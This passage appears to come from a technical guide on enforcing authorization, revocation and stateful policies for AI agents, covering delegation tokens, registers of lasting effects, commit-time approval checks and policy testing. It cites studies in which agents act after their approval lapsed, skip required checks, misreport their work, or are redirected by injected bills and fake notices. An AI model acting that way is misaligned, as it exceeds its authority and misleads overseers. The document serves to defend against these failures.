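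OAuth, the usual standard for giving software limited access to an account, offers less. Its tokens can list the parties in a delegation chain, but as Muruaga points out, recording the chain doesn't narrow anyone's rights. An Internet-Draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, adds the acting agent's name alongside that of the person it acts for. An agent has to contact the authorization server at each delegation to get a narrower OAuth token. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), an individual draft and not a standard, proposes letting the holder create the narrower token offline. It also requires the holder to sign each call with a private key, so a thief can't use the token without the key.

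A spending ceiling in a token doesn't limit the total budget an agent can give its helpers. In Prakash's design, the service checks that the declared budget isn't negative but doesn't track what the agent has spent. The research analyst could give 100 helpers $0.10 each, for a total of $10 under a ceiling of $0.50, and every token would be valid. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents. In his tests, the design rejected all 600 attempted attacks, but none of the six types of attack involved overspending in total.

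### When the parent loses its authority

Suppose the company withdraws the assistant's authority at noon while its helpers are still working. If the helpers' tokens stop working only when they expire, a 30-minute token issued at 11:50 remains usable until 12:20. Prakash accepts this delay and recommends lifetimes under an hour instead of a system for revoking tokens.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) checks for revocation at every call. Its gateway follows the chain from the helper's token back to the original and refuses the call if any link is no longer valid. Once a link is revoked, the helpers lose their authority at their next call, but the gateway needs an up-to-date record of revocations.

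Neither method stops work that an outside service has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and confirms that the local process has ended. Before the shutdown, the task had queued a message and made a reservation with a provider. A remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the action.

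The solution gives each grant of authority a version number. To revoke version 7, the company moves to version 8 and stops issuing anything under version 7. Each provider then installs a fence, which blocks further requests under version 7, and reports the requests it had already accepted. The company can call the shutdown complete only when every provider has done this and every message between them is accounted for. If a provider such as a bank can't supply the evidence, the result is "indeterminate", however long the company waits.

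Zhu and Wang tested this with simulated providers. A scheduled action still went through in both runs that only cancelled the task, and in a run that revoked the authority centrally without fences. The action did not go through in either run that combined revocation with fences. These runs show how the mechanism works, but real providers may not offer fences.

Some helpers work for more than one parent. If a helper serves both the finance assistant and the audit team, shutting it down would also stop the audit team's work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent source of authority remains. Zhu and Wang add that the helper can't silently continue the assistant's jobs under the audit team's authority. Someone has to establish that the audit team's authority covers each job and explicitly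 move the job to that authority.

### Keeping the history with the work

Narrow rights don't prevent a leak that several agents cause together. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, give an example with three agents:

| Agent | What its own record shows | Confidential read? | Outside message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | reads the payroll | yes | no |
| Finance | puts the figures it received into a budget report | no | no |
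| Sales | sends the report to a customer | no | yes |

A monitor that used only the sales agent's record would allow the message. The sales agent can receive the payroll figures from another agent even if it doesn't have permission to open the payroll itself.

The monitor therefore has to pass the history along with the data, in both directions. A helper inherits `exposed` from its parent, as described earlier. If a helper reads a confidential ledger and returns a summary, the monitor must also set the parent's `exposed` to true. Otherwise, the parent could email the summary to a supplier.

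Chen and colleagues send every agent's actions through one enforcement point, which keeps the session's history outside the agents. When a tool returns a sensitive value, the enforcement point records the value and its source. If a phone number from the contact list later appears in an email, the system uses this record to identify where the number came from, rather than relying on the agent to report it. An average calculated from payroll figures may not match any recorded value, so this method alone could miss it.

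On 1,220 benchmark cases, the system caught 96.6% of unsafe actions and intervened in 2.0% of safe ones. The cases cover many kinds of unsafe action, so these scores don't measure how well it follows data between agents. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can trace only values that pass through the points it observes. According to Infosecurity Magazine, about 1,200 supposedly isolated test agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, so records kept separately for each agent were incomplete.

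### Three ways to share history

A monitor can look up the history in a shared store, read it from a token passed along with the work, or reconstruct it from recorded links between events, as Palumbo and colleagues do with a dependency graph.

| | Shared store | State in the token | Causal links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | every monitor uses the same current state, if each check and update is indivisible | each copy shows the state when it was issued, so copies drift apart | shows what influenced an action, if the record is complete |
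| Delay | a network request for each decision, and a queue when many agents act at once | a quick local check, but the token grows with each delegation | more work as the graph grows, and a wait for missing events |
| Failure | an outage stops all work or leaves the rules unenforced | work continues offline, but a revocation may not arrive | a missing link can hide a leak |

Suppose helpers A and B start with tokens that record no confidential reads. A reads a confidential ledger and saves the figures in a shared file, and B then emails that file to a supplier. B's token still records no confidential read, so a monitor that relied on it would allow the email. A monitor that used a causal record would catch this because the record links the email to the ledger through the file.

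Causal links are a poor basis for budgets. If A and B each make a $3,000 payment and neither payment influences the other, following the links back from B's payment won't lead to A's. The monitor needs to total all payments, whatever caused them.

Combining the methods therefore makes sense. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao put fixed facts in the token, such as the permitted action and its expiry, while their gateway checks the remaining budget and any revocations. A team could add causal links for its rules about data.

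### Sessions in Amazon's service

AWS's managed service stores the history and starts an empty one whenever the caller supplies a new session ID. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes how a token carries the ID from one component to the next.

When a request goes through a gateway to an agent, and the agent then calls a tool through a gateway, the service attaches a signed token that lasts 15 minutes. The token contains the session ID, the original caller's identity and the list of services the request has passed through, so later tool calls count towards the same history. The documentation doesn't list narrower permissions or a share of a budget among the token's contents, so a team that wants to restrict a helper agent needs separate rules.

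The service forwards this token automatically only between its own components in the same AWS account and Region. If the request goes through other software, such as a company's own server cluster, that software has to forward the token. AWS warns that temporal policies don't control requests between a gateway and an agent in different accounts or Regions. A helper agent in another account or Region could therefore take actions that the shared history doesn't include.

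A new session also resets every limit. If the company caps payments at $5,000 per session, the assistant could pay out $50,000 over ten sessions. A policy change has a similar effect because it ends open sessions. If the assistant has spent $4,900 when an administrator corrects an unrelated temporal rule, the next request fails with an error, the application starts a new session, and the assistant can spend another $5,000.

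AWS recommends one session per conversation in most cases. For limits that should cover all of a user's conversations, it suggests one stable session ID per user, but this makes other rules too broad. For example, if opening a confidential ledger triggers a ban on outside email, the ban also applies in the user's unrelated conversations. Each request carries only one session ID, so the service can't count payments by user while tracking confidential reads by conversation.

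Using the same ID for every employee doesn't create a company-wide cap, because each authenticated caller still has a separate history. A gateway without authentication combines callers' histories, but AWS says temporal policies on such gateways are only advisory.

### Deciding whose history counts

If starting a new session shouldn't change a rule's result, the rule must be checked against a history that outlasts the session. That history should cover everyone who can use up the same budget or affect the same resource.

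| Rule | Whose history counts | What could happen with separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| At most $5,000 in payments a day | the company's | each session pays out $5,000 |
| At most ten transfers a day per user | the user's | a new conversation allows ten more |
| At most three refunds an hour per account | the customer account's | two employees' agents make six |
| Pay each approved invoice once | the invoice's | a second session pays it again |
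| No outside email after a confidential read | that of every context the data reaches | a new session emails saved notes |
| Helpers stay within the parent's rights and budget | that of the original grant and everything delegated from it | a helper starts with a full budget |
| Look up an address before posting a parcel | the task's | nothing, if each task has one session |

Muruaga's guarantees assume that an attacker can't operate across sessions. That assumption is unsafe for the first six rules if an agent or user can start a new session at will.

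With AWS's service, the company therefore has to enforce its $5,000 cap elsewhere, for example with a ledger that every payment tool must use or a bank account with a fixed daily balance. One faulty agent could still spend all $5,000 early in the day and block everyone else's payments. To prevent this, the company can divide the budget among its users, as the parent divided $3,000 among its helpers.

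## Controlling lasting effects and changes after approval

A lasting effect is a change that remains after the task ends. For example, the finance assistant might schedule a monthly payment, issue a credential to a contractor, share a ledger folder with the auditor, publish a software package, or save a note in its memory that it will follow in later sessions. Closing the assistant's session does not undo any of these changes. The company's fifth rule covers all of them.

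### What remains when a session ends

The authority lasts because other systems hold it. The bank makes the monthly payment and the file server lets the auditor in, and neither contacts the assistant first. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats this lasting authority as a different kind of risk from lasting memory. A scheduled agent may keep changing live systems after the policies and assumptions behind its job have changed.

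*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that, in tests of command-line agents, scheduled tasks survived when a session resumed, but the commands for listing and stopping them were unreliable. One scheduled task persisted but never ran. *When Consent Outlives Context* examined eight coding agents and found that earlier approvals can also stay in force across tasks and sessions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found almost no work on expiring an agent's credentials or on tracing which credential allowed which effect.

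### A register of lasting effects

The finance assistant's monitor already keeps a list called `effects_live`. To serve as a register, the list has to outlast the session and give each effect an owner, a purpose and an expiry date. The owner should be a person or team, since the agent may be gone when something goes wrong. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the assistant creates an effect, the monitor checks that someone has approved it on these exact terms.
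2. As with a budget reservation, the monitor writes the entry before it sends the request. It then adds the identifier that the service returns.
3. When the assistant asks to finish the task, the monitor refuses until each effect from that task has either an approval to remain or a confirmed removal.
4. After a removal, the monitor asks the service that held the effect whether it has gone, and only then closes the entry.

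Expiry works best when the issuing service enforces it, so the monitor can refuse any request for a credential that the service won't expire automatically. A ten-minute credential then stops working on time whether or not the assistant is still running. This lets the company allow some temporary credentials without individual approval, although the effects of anything the assistant did with them may remain.

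*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends recording each credential's environment and permitted tools, and treats task completion as a reason to revoke the credential. It distinguishes retired credentials from deleted ones because auditors still need the records of retired ones. In *Lingering Authority* (2026), temporary permissions are withdrawn even earlier, when the agent finishes the step that needed them. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends recording how to compensate for a call that is already under way and can't be cancelled.

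The final check matters because agents often leave things behind. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 jobs such as repairing servers. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, but only 38.9% of the cleanup checks. All 18 combinations left something behind, but only two of the jobs had cleanup checks, so the 38.9% figure is a poor guide to other work.

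### A recurring payment

Suppose office cleaning costs $400 a month, and the assistant tries to set up a standing order, which tells the bank to pay automatically.

| Event | Decision | Register |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant requests $400 a month with no end date | refuse; nobody has approved it | no entry |
| 2. The office manager approves six payments, from November 1 to April 1 | – | approval recorded |
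| 3. The assistant requests a standing order on those terms | allow | active; owner: office manager; purpose: cleaning; ends after April 1 |
| 4. The assistant asks to finish the task | allow | unchanged |
| 5. On January 10, a new session asks the bank to cancel the order | allow | removal requested |
| 6. The bank's list no longer includes the order | – | retired |

If the order were still on the bank's list at step 6, the entry would stay open and the monitor would alert the office manager. Cancelling the order stops the last three payments but doesn't recover the $1,200 already paid.

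The standing order also affects the invoice approval rule and the daily cap. The company requires approval of each invoice, but the bank will pay before the later invoices arrive. The company must either accept the manager's approval as covering all six invoices, up to $2,400, or have the assistant schedule a monthly reminder instead of a payment. The bank also makes these payments without going through the monitor, so on each payment date the monitor should reserve $400 of the daily cap before it allows any other payment, which leaves $4,600.

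### Notes in the agent's memory

A note in the agent's memory such as "Hartley Cleaning now uses the account ending in 88" can redirect payments for months. The monitor should treat writing to memory as an action, record where the note's content came from, and require approval for any note that tells later sessions what to do. A note should never count as proof of approval, because the agent could have written it itself.

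*MemTX* (2026) describes a system that stores an agent's new notes as drafts. In its example, a refund stays blocked until the agent either commits or drops the draft note that the customer qualifies. If a committed note later proves wrong, the system follows recorded links to repair whatever the agent derived from it.

Those links also matter when a note is deleted, because a summary may repeat its contents. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an audit that deleted only the original entries. Tests that tried to extract the deleted text still gave scores of 0.20 with Gemma and 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini for the worst-affected layer of memory. To confirm removal, the monitor has to check summaries as well as the original note.

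### Which effects the company can undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides actions into three kinds, following earlier work on long database transactions. Each kind calls for a different rule.

| Kind | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | another action restores the earlier state exactly | editing a private draft | save the earlier state first, then allow |
| Compensable | exact restoration is impossible, but a later action makes the result acceptable | paying an invoice that the supplier can refund | get approval that names the remedy, its deadline and what will remain |
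| Irreversible | no remedy exists, or it costs too much | emailing a ledger to an outsider | get approval of the exact action and hold it until the last possible moment |

An action may not be fully reversible even if it has an "undo" button. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: there is a complete record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Removing the auditor's access to a folder therefore restores the earlier state only if the auditor never opened it. Waghmare and Sufi's software requires approval for any action it can't classify as exactly restorable.

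Undoing one change can also destroy another. If a colleague adds a paragraph after the assistant edits a file, restoring the old copy deletes that paragraph. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, merging the versions preserved later edits to separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. The tests used small artificial files and did not include simultaneous edits.

The classes are uncertain. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the original ones for only 75 tools and were stricter for 67. A company should test a tool's undo procedure on its own systems before relying on a published class.

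For irreversible effects, *Cordon* (2026) proposes holding a task's pending actions until software can check them together. Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint is not a substitute because, as *Always-On Agents* warns, the restored agent may word a request slightly differently, so the outside service treats it as new and carries it out again.

### When the facts change after approval

At 9:00, a manager approves invoice 1042 for $400 from Hartley Cleaning, whose account ends in 17. At 9:30, someone changes the account in the supplier's record to one ending in 88. At 10:00, the assistant pays the invoice. The approval rule so far compares only the invoice, supplier and amount. These all match, so the money goes to the new account.

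To prevent this, the approval has to include the account number and the version of the supplier's bank details that the manager saw:

```
allow payment only if one unused approval
  has the same invoice, supplier, account and amount,
  and the supplier's bank details are still at the approved version;
mark the approval as used
```

Including the account number stops the assistant from paying account 88 under an approval for account 17. Checking the version also stops a payment to account 17 if the supplier has closed it. After either refusal, the manager has to approve the new details. Marking the approval as used prevents a second payment if the check and the marking are one indivisible step, as with a reservation.

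The check has to happen when the payment is made, because the bank details could change after an earlier check. If one payment service holds the supplier records and sends the money, it can check the details and pay in a single transaction. An outside bank can't read the company's records, so the company could lock the supplier's details until the bank accepts the payment.

### Requiring one complete approval

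*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about such faults, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, something changed after approval, such as the contents of a script. In the other 12, the approval never covered what the product did. For example, one approval dialog hid some of a command's arguments. Because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, the set shows what can go wrong but not how often.

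His remedy, commit-time authorization, requires five things when the effect happens: a live approval, current facts, completed earlier steps, an exact match with the request, and a course of action that nobody has cancelled. All five must belong to the same approval. Suppose approval A covers version 7 of a supplier's bank details and is still live. The details move to version 8, and a manager grants approval B for that version but then withdraws it. A program that checks each condition separately finds a live approval in A and the current version in B, so it pays, although no valid approval covers the payment. If *J* is an approval and *c* a condition, that program tests

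∀*c* ∃*J*: *J* meets *c*,

when it should test

∃*J* ∀*c*: *J* meets *c*.

A monitor called CommitGate checks for a complete approval, and the service that makes the change checks again in the same transaction as the change. If a separate service holds the approvals, that service issues a single-use reservation for the exact action and resource version. If someone then withdraws the approval, the reservation can remain valid until it expires. If reservations expire after ten seconds, the company has to accept that a withdrawal may take roughly that long to take effect.

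Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice such changes on their own. Five models carried out 18 artificial tasks, each with two different changes partway through. The models' instructions allowed an action only while its approval and conditions still held. The table counts runs in which the agent finished the task without valid authority and no monitor intervened.

| Model | No signal | Received a notice | Could check the status |
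|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The totals for Fable leave out runs that its provider refused to answer. Without a signal, the agents could not discover some of the changes. Their tools could have revealed 14 of them, but the four models with complete results still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those cases. Notices helped greatly, but a change can come after the agent's last chance to read one. In LangChain, a common agent framework, 28 changes went through after their authority had lapsed, and the agent had no turn to react. In matched runs with the new checks, the software refused all 28.

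No unauthorized change got past the protected services, but this was almost certain because the services and the scoring program applied the same rule. The tests used unmodified versions of LangChain and the coding agent OpenHands, which makes it more credible that the method works with existing software. However, Santos-Grueiro chose the policies and timed the changes, so the results can't be used to predict how often approvals lapse in ordinary use. The checks added less than a millisecond on average. They also blocked some harmless actions after an irrelevant field changed, which is why the Hartley rule uses the version of the bank details instead of the version of the whole supplier record.

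### Choosing which facts to bind

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, binds an authorization to both the action and selected facts about why it was allowed. When the monitor authorizes action *a* in state *z*, it computes

*τ* = MAC*ₖ*(*a*, *π*(*z*), *n*).

Here *π*(*z*) selects the relevant facts, such as the policy version and who holds the authority, and *n* is a single-use number. MAC*ₖ* is a code that only a holder of the secret key *k* can produce. Just before execution, the system verifies the code against the current action and facts, checks for revocation, and marks *n* as used. It blocks the action if there is any mismatch.

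Shu took 10,302 tool calls from AgentDojo and used a separate program to change the circumstances after authorization. The changes invalidated 4,403 of the calls.

| What the system checked | Invalid calls executed |
|---|---|
| Authorization before the change only | 4,403 |
| The action at execution | 2,665 |
| The authorization facts at execution | 1,719 |
| Both at execution | 0 |

All four versions allowed the 5,899 calls that were still valid. The zero comes from a limited test, in which the program changed only facts that *π* includes. On 2,560 attacks from CONTINUITY, a test suite by other researchers, the full system let through 25% of the invalid effects. Many of these attacks depended on facts that *π* leaves out, such as where data came from. CONTINUITY's own defence let none through, but the same researchers developed both the defence and the suite.

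Binding too much also causes problems. An earlier version required the authorization record to keep the same internal ID, so it refused valid actions when other software recreated an otherwise identical record. For the Hartley payment, *π* should include the bank account and the manager's approval but not the supplier's phone number.

The method also doesn't check whether the original action was wise. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 1.6% of runs with or without it. Shu's tests and the outside suite both use artificial scenarios, so they are better evidence of which checks work than of failure rates in a company.

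### Linking effects to obligations, evidence and budgets

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the check to the whole task. Before the agent reads outside data, a model turns the user's request into a contract that lists permitted effects, required steps, acceptable evidence for each important argument, and conditions for completion. Software checks the contract's structure. During the task, a ledger records the evidence, the state of each obligation, the number of calls remaining, and the certificates issued and used.

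For "pay invoice 1042", the obligations are to read the invoice and then make one payment. The invoice supplies the recipient and amount. If the proposed payment matches this evidence and one call remains, the monitor issues a single-use certificate for that exact payment. After the agent makes the call, the monitor compares the bank's response with the certificate. The obligation stays open if the payment fails or its arguments differ from those in the certificate, so the agent can't close it just by reporting that it has paid.

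None of the 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded with TraceGrant, compared with 9.6% without a defence. TraceGrant lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 85.3% to 80.7% and raised the average time from 22.9 to 30.2 seconds. It also stopped all 400 attacks in a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where 85% succeeded without a defence.

A harder test used 100 high-risk AgentDojo cases with attacks designed against TraceGrant, and two of the attacks succeeded. In one, the attacker changed the account number and amount in a bill that the user had asked the agent to pay, and the ledger correctly linked the payment to the false bill. In the other, a fake notice from a landlord led the agent to change the recipient of a recurring rent payment. The contract required evidence for the payment's ID and amount but not for the recipient, which was an optional field.

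Tying an approval to exact details doesn't help if an attacker has already falsified them. The finance company should take account numbers from its own supplier records and confirm any change through a contact it already has. It should also require fresh approval whenever the assistant changes an entry in the register, because one altered recipient can redirect every later payment.

The 100 cases are more demanding than the standard attacks, but 2% isn't an estimate of real losses because Liao and colleagues selected the cases for their risk. The benchmark tasks are also short and fairly structured. Liao and colleagues leave long-running tasks, work across sessions, and simultaneous actions to future research, although a recurring payment can involve all three.

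## Testing a policy and putting it into service

A policy can let a violation through or block work that the agent is supposed to do, so tests have to cover both faults. Testing starts with the checks that take the least effort, which need only the rules and not a running agent.

### Checking the rules against each other

Two rules can contradict each other, like the two-hour approvals and the four-hour cooling-off period described earlier. A rule can also be dead, meaning it never applies. For example, a ban on `pay_supplier` is dead once someone renames the tool. Finally, a policy can let the agent reach a stuck state, from which it can't finish its task.

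The finance assistant's rules can leave it stuck. Suppose an outside provider issues the assistant's temporary credentials, and the monitor refuses "finish the task" while a credential is live. After the assistant reads a ledger, the ban on outside messages also blocks its request to delete the credential.

| `exposed` | Credential live? | Delete the credential | Finish the task |
|---|---|---|---|
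| false | no | nothing to delete | allow |
| true | no | nothing to delete | allow |
| false | yes | allow | refuse until deleted |
| true | yes | refuse | refuse |

In the last row, the assistant can do nothing until someone authorizes a release, and the credential stays live in the meantime. The company can fix this by exempting deletion requests that contain only the credential's ID.

A program can find dead rules and stuck states automatically. It begins at the starting state, tries every request there and in each new state it reaches, and records the states and the rules that applied. Any rule that never applied is dead. The program then works backwards from the finished states, and any recorded state it can't reach this way is stuck, meaning the agent can't finish from there. To limit the number of states, the team testing the policy replaces exact amounts with a few values, such as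 "enough budget left" and "not enough".

The team should repeat these checks whenever it changes the policy. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for stateful agent policies, found that checking requests one by one can miss legitimate workflows that a revision has broken. Confirming that one run still succeeds can miss them too. It is safer to keep a list of jobs that must remain possible and test all of them, including those that do the same steps in a different order.

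### Letting a model propose and a solver verify

In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts the policy from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and records of attacks, and a solver checks it. Harmless tasks reveal rules that are too strict, and successful attacks reveal missing ones. The model may use an attack only to tighten the policy.

The rules refer to a fixed set of facts about each request, such as whether it sends data outside and where the recipient's address came from. Each fact has only a few possible values, so the solver, Z3, can cover every combination. For a safety assertion *A*, it looks for a combination of facts *r* and a decision *v* such that

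*r* is valid ∧ the policy gives *v* for *r* ∧ *A* is false for (*r*, *v*).

Suppose the assertion is that no message goes to an address taken from injected text, and a draft rule allows any address the agent has come across. The solver would return a request with an injected address and the decision "allow". The model then revises the rule, and the solver checks it again. Once the solver finds no counterexample to any assertion, an administrator confirms the policy and the system freezes it.

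The solver's proof covers only the listed facts, which may not match the real request. If nobody has marked calendar invitations as sending data outside, the solver won't find a leak through them. A language model supplies some of the facts while the agent runs, including where certain arguments came from, and it can get them wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe no check for dead rules or stuck states, so a team would have to add one.

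The researchers tested the policies on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often depend on what the agent finds along the way. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without a defence. The share of harmless tasks completed fell by up to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers split task-attack pairs between training and testing, so the same user task could appear in both, which may make these results look too good.

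A policy made for one set of tools did badly on another. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, a policy developed on AgentDojo stopped every attack in AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10% of the harmless tasks, compared with 60% under a policy made for AgentDyn. A solver that checks only for unsafe permissions can't detect this problem, because a policy that refuses nearly every action is still safe.

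### Searching for permitted violations

The next step is to search for a sequence of actions that the policy permits and that still breaks the invariant. Pandey and colleagues built a program for this, AL-SYNTH, which uses a solver and no language model. The team describes each action by the condition under which it is permitted and its effect on the state. For sequences of length *n*, the solver looks for states and actions such that

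*s*₀ is the starting state ∧ every *a*ᵢ is permitted in *s*ᵢ₋₁ and leads to *s*ᵢ ∧ *s*ₙ breaks the policy.

AL-SYNTH increases *n* until the solver finds an answer, so the first answer is as short as possible. To test a particular monitor, it adds the condition that none of the monitor's checks would catch the sequence.

A version of the $5,000 cap might add the requested amount to completed payments but ignore payments in progress. In the shortest counterexample, the agent requests $3,000, then requests another $3,000 before the first payment completes. An example this short makes the fault easy to diagnose.

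To check the solver, Pandey and colleagues wrote a second program that tries every sequence on small models. They confirmed that each sequence from the solver was permitted and harmful, that both programs found the same complete set, and that their shortest examples had the same length. These checks rule out many errors in the solver's encoding, but they don't show that the model of the tools is accurate. A team should therefore replay each sequence on the real tools in a test system, as *Agenra* does before it reports a violation.

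On one small model with 11 actions, finding a shortest example took about 0.02 to 0.07 seconds at every depth up to twelve. Listing all the examples became much slower with depth, going from 0.02 seconds for 1 example at depth three to 118 seconds for 29,337 examples at depth seven. A team needs only one example to start a repair, so listing them all is mainly useful for checking the solver.

A search that finds nothing up to depth twelve would still miss a fault that appears only on the fifty-first payment. The team can scale the problem down, for example to a cap of $5 with payments of $1 or $2, so that a short sequence can reach the limit. For a simple invariant, the team can also prove that if the invariant holds before a permitted request, it still holds afterward, which covers sequences of every length.

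*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) lists three repairs for a sequence that breaks a policy but was permitted: move a check, add one, or give an existing check more information. The right choice depends on where the protected quantity changes. If the assistant converts an invoice from euros to dollars after the monitor has checked the amount, the check should move after the conversion. If other agents' payments add to the total, the check needs information about those payments. The team should keep each sequence it finds as a test for later versions.

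### Replaying one request under several policies

Comparing policies with a live agent is difficult because the agent may act differently each time. One policy may be tested on a request to delete a file and another on a request to read it. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) avoids this with paired replay. The model makes its request once, and the test system then submits that request under every policy, restoring the same starting state before each trial.

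One evaluation tested four policies on 128 attack scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, with five small models and ten repetitions. One policy accepted any action from an agent with a valid credential. The other three allowed only the actions and resources the task needed. Of these three, one also required proof that the sender held a secret key, and another used a separate policy program called OPA.

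After reading the planted instructions, the models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. The broad policy let 1,649 of them take effect, and the three narrower policies let none through. The other 405 failed even under the broad policy, so they can't be counted as attacks that the narrower policies prevented. None of the four policies refused any of the 2,463 permitted requests. The median request took about 2 milliseconds under the broad policy and 14 to 24 milliseconds with OPA.

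A correct list of permitted actions should produce that zero, and the lists didn't take earlier actions into account. In an earlier pilot, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice under such a list. A later pilot used a counting policy, but the agent never reached the policy's limit, so the pilot couldn't show whether counting helps. Scenarios for testing a trajectory policy have to include repeated payments, reads followed by emails, and other sequences in which the history matters.

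Replay also becomes less informative after the first refusal. If an old log shows a $900 payment followed by a report that the invoice is paid, a policy that refuses the payment would have changed what the agent did next. The team can trust the replay up to the refusal but needs a new run to find out what the agent would do afterward.

### Good outcomes after skipped checks

Recorded runs can also reveal violations that happened to end in the correct result. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks to cancel a flight and says that the booking was made that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. Some agents cancel the flight without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the final database is correct and an ordinary test counts the run as a success.

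The method uses ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into a short checking program for each tool that changes data. The method then replays these programs over the recorded runs. Whenever a program would look up a fact, such as the booking date, the method searches the earlier part of the run for that lookup or an equivalent one. If it finds neither, the run is a near miss.

Six models each made 200 runs on airline tasks. In 8% to 17% of the runs that called a tool that changes data, the agent reached the correct result but skipped a required lookup. Most often, it failed to check a flight's status before changing a booking. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tested an agent without a guard and found that 25% of the changes in successful airline runs, and 48% in retail runs, lacked a required lookup. These figures aren't comparable with the 8% to 17% because they count individual calls instead of runs.

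The detector needs testing too. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched every label, but code written by GPT-5.1-Codex raised so many false alarms that only 35% to 41% of its reports were correct.

A lookup in the log doesn't prove that the agent used the result. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of long company rulebooks, found that agents often run a required check and then act against its outcome. It also found that the agents' own reports were the least reliable part of the record. A lack of error messages is no better as evidence. On the airline tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), 78% of failures left the database wrong without producing an error. A team should therefore compare the log with the actual accounts, files and credentials.

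A frequent near miss often means the policy lacks an "A before B" rule. ToolGuard's checking programs can also look up the booking date themselves, so when they run as a live guard, the decision no longer depends on whether the agent checked it.

### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what a company needs to know.

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | forbidden actions that took effect | all forbidden actions the agent requested |
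| Wrong refusals | permitted actions that the monitor refused | all permitted actions the agent requested |
| Completed tasks | tasks with the right result and no violation | all tasks, including abandoned ones |
| Delay | extra time, both typical and worst | each decision and each whole task |

The first two need someone to decide which actions were really forbidden. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a test of a language model that checks agents' actions, shows errors in both directions. The checker blocked a valid request because it required another formal offer of insurance after the customer had declined it. It also accepted an agent's claim that a gift card covered a fare difference, although the card's balance was too low. The booking system rejected that payment, so a count of completed violations would have missed the checker's mistake.

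A test with no failures still leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a failure | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, except in very small tests. If one run fails, the company needs more runs, about 4,700 in total, to reach a bound of 0.1%.

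Repeating a scenario adds less evidence than testing a new one. Hagverdiyev's 1,280 attack runs for each model are ten repetitions of 128 scenarios. If all the runs were independent, zero failures would give an upper bound of 0.23% on the failure rate. If repetitions of a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 128 separate observations, and the bound would be 2.3%. These bounds apply to the failure rate on work like the test, whereas *Sapien*'s worst-case evaluation examines which attacks the policy makes impossible.

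### Running in log-only mode

In log-only mode, the monitor evaluates real requests and records its decisions but refuses nothing. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) draws the same distinction between monitoring, which only detects violations, and enforcement, which prevents them. Because log-only mode gives no protection, the company has to keep its existing controls on.

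A stateful policy raises a problem here. When the monitor flags a payment in log-only mode, the payment still goes through, so the real total differs from the total under enforcement. The finance assistant's four payments show the effect:

| Payment | Real total | Total if the cap had been enforced |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000, allow |
| $2,500 | $4,500 | $4,500, allow |
| $900 | $5,400, flag | $4,500, refuse |
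| $400 | $5,800, flag | $4,900, allow |

If the monitor kept only the real total, the company would conclude that the policy blocks two payments, although enforcement would have blocked only one. The monitor should keep both totals, the real one to track how much money left the account and the other to estimate how many refusals the policy would cause. That estimate may be wrong, because an agent that had received a refusal might have made different requests.

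Someone then has to sort the flagged actions into real violations, badly written rules and faulty records. Faulty records may be common at first. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent systems often enter production only partly integrated, and that structural defects then hide the task errors a monitor is meant to detect. Many alerts in the first week may come from a tool that sends its results in the wrong format.

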